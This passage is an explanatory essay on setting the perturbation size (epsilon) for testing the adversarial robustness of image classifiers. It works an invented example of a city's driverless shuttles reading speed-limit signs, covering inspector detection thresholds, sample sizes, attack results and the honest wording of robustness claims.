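Driving shows how strict the first condition is. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the standard levels of automation. At level 4, the car needs no human intervention in the situations it is designed for, so recognition is the relevant threshold. At level 3, a person must take over when the car prompts them. This provides only limited supervision, because a car that confidently misreads a sign may never prompt them. Even at level 2, an attentive driver sees the road, not the camera's image file, and would miss any tampering between the two.

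Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling one. The usual example is a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over by themselves, so the car has to cope with a missing one. Another example is a number plate altered to fool a traffic camera. If a disputed fine leads a person to look at the photograph, a subtle alteration gives the driver no advantage over mud or a reflective spray.

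They concede that subtlety can help an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or continue it for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually try a visible one, so a defence that assumes invisibility protects only against attackers who insist on it. The argument dates from 2018, and a convincing counterexample may have appeared since. Even so, a developer who wants to use a noticing threshold should have to identify who would notice.

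Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack with no perturbation, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against the smaller BSI network, this would take about 38 attempts on average. A claim about security should therefore also count errors on unaltered inputs as failures, by using robust accuracy as well as the attack success rate.

If inspectors protect the system, epsilon should be the perturbation size at which they catch nearly every change, because at the conventional 50% threshold they still miss half of the changes. If the model acts alone, epsilon should be the largest size at which people still recognise nearly every input, because beyond that a growing share of inputs has no correct answer.

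### A worked example

This example is invented. A city wants driverless shuttles to read temporary speed-limit signs at roadworks. The attacker it worries about can cover a sign with a thin printed film. Human drivers would soon report a sign that was missing or showed the wrong limit, but probably not one that still read "30" and merely looked dirty. The attacker therefore has to leave the sign readable.

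The city considers two plans. In one, an inspector checks every sign before the shuttles start and removes any that look altered. In the other, nobody checks.

The classifier receives 64 × 64 colour pictures with values from 0 to 255. The city measures each film by its L-infinity size in grey levels. Stickers and bags need their own tests.

**The tolerable failure rate.** Before any attack testing, the transport authority decides that the classifier may misread at most 5% of pictures, including unaltered ones, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. It accepts a rate this high because the shuttles never exceed 40 km/h, regardless of what a sign shows. A motorway operator would need a much lower rate.

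**The noticing threshold.** The city puts films with different patterns on real signs and mixes these signs into the inspectors' normal rounds, so the inspectors are no more alert than usual. They remove 58% of signs with the hardest pattern to see at 4 grey levels and 95% (190 of 200) at 6. They also remove 4% of clean signs. With inspection, the required epsilon is 6 grey levels.

**The recognition threshold.** People read 300 signs altered by attacks on a robust network, which affect human readers more than attacks on an ordinary network. At a perturbation of 12 grey levels, they read all 300 correctly, so the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 1.0%. At 16 grey levels, 14 of the signs lose their meaning. Without inspection, the required epsilon is 12 grey levels.

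**The sample size.** The rule for passing is a one-sided confidence bound. If k of n pictures fail, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures from n. For 2,000 pictures, the bound stays below 5% if at most 83 fail. If the classifier's true failure rate were 4%, it would have only a 66% chance of passing. With 4,000 pictures, the limit is 177 failures and the chance of passing rises to 92%, so the city uses 4,000. Each picture shows a different sign, because 4,000 pictures of 200 signs would contain much less information. The signs are drawn at random from the routes and kept out of training.

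The testers give the attacker full knowledge of the model. They run three attacks: AutoAttack, a search for the smallest successful change, and an attack adapted to this classifier. They count a picture as misread if any of the three succeeds. They attack the image files directly, which allows finer control than a printed film would and so probably overstates the danger. They also calculate certified accuracy by bound propagation.

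| Epsilon (grey levels) | Signs removed by inspectors | Misread under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 1 | not tested | 1.6% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.1% | 91% |
| 4 | 58% | 2.9% | 66% |
| 6 | 95% | 3.9% | 31% |
| 8 | 99% | 6.3% | 12% |
| 12 | 100% | 13.6% | 0% |

Without inspection, the classifier fails because attacks at 12 grey levels fool it on 544 of 4,000 pictures, far above the limit. Stronger attacks could only raise that number.

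With inspection, the attacks succeed on 156 pictures at 6 grey levels. That is 3.9%, with an upper bound of 4.4%, so the classifier passes, at least against these attacks.

Because an attacker can choose which sign to cover, the authority might want the same assurance for each of 43 types of sign. It would then need a separate sample for each, or about 172,000 pictures in all.

### When the required epsilon cannot be certified

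The authority might insist on a proof. The classifier must then have a correct, certified answer for 95% of pictures, but at 6 grey levels it has one for only 31%. It meets the requirement only at 1 grey level, where 96.5% of pictures have a correct, certified answer and the lower bound is 96.0%.

The city chose an epsilon of 6 by observing inspectors. Lowering it to 1 would make it possible to call the model certified, but inspectors would still miss the same films, because the limits of current proof methods don't affect what inspectors can see.

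Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest a fallback when a certified radius is too small, such as a slower verification method or a human decision. The shuttles could slow to 20 km/h whenever they lack a certificate at 6. They would then pass at least 69% of signs at that speed, which is safe but too slow for a practical bus service. A slower verifier might certify more pictures, but no proof of a correct answer can exist for 3.9% of pictures, because the classifier has already failed on them.

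The city can also give attackers fewer opportunities. Inspection has already halved the required epsilon from 12 to 6. If roadworks crews transmitted the speed limit to the shuttles by authenticated radio, a misread sign would matter much less. Without that, the authority has to decide whether attack tests are enough for a vehicle limited to 40 km/h. It might reasonably accept them here, provided it repeats the tests when stronger attacks appear. If it requires proof, the classifier fails under both plans.

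### Wording the claim

A sound claim for the plan with inspection could read:

> The classifier takes 64 × 64 colour pictures with values from 0 to 255. We tested L-infinity changes of up to 6 grey levels (6/255), because inspectors removed 190 of 200 signs altered by that amount. We used three attacks with full knowledge of the model: AutoAttack, a minimum-distance search and an attack adapted to this model. Under these attacks, the classifier got 156 of 4,000 pictures wrong (3.9%), including any it already got wrong without an attack. Each picture shows a different sign, drawn at random from the shuttle routes. With 95% confidence, the error rate on such pictures under these attacks is at most 4.4%. Stronger attacks might cause more errors. We have proved robustness only up to 1 grey level, where 96.5% of the test pictures have a correct certified answer. The claim assumes that an inspector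 checks every sign before service. It does not cover stickers, rotation, or covered or replaced signs.

The same results could also produce this:

> The classifier is certified 97% robust against imperceptible attacks.

Each part of the short version has some basis. Of the 3,952 pictures that the classifier read correctly without an attack, it still read 97% correctly under attack at 6 grey levels, but this leaves out the 48 it had already misread. "Certified" is true at 1 grey level, where the certified figure is 96.5%, but at 6 that figure is 31%. The city chose 6 because inspectors usually notice a change of that size, so "imperceptible" is wrong at that level. A buyer who read only the short version might reasonably cancel the inspections, which would expose the classifier to films of 12 grey levels, at which it misreads more than one sign in eight.
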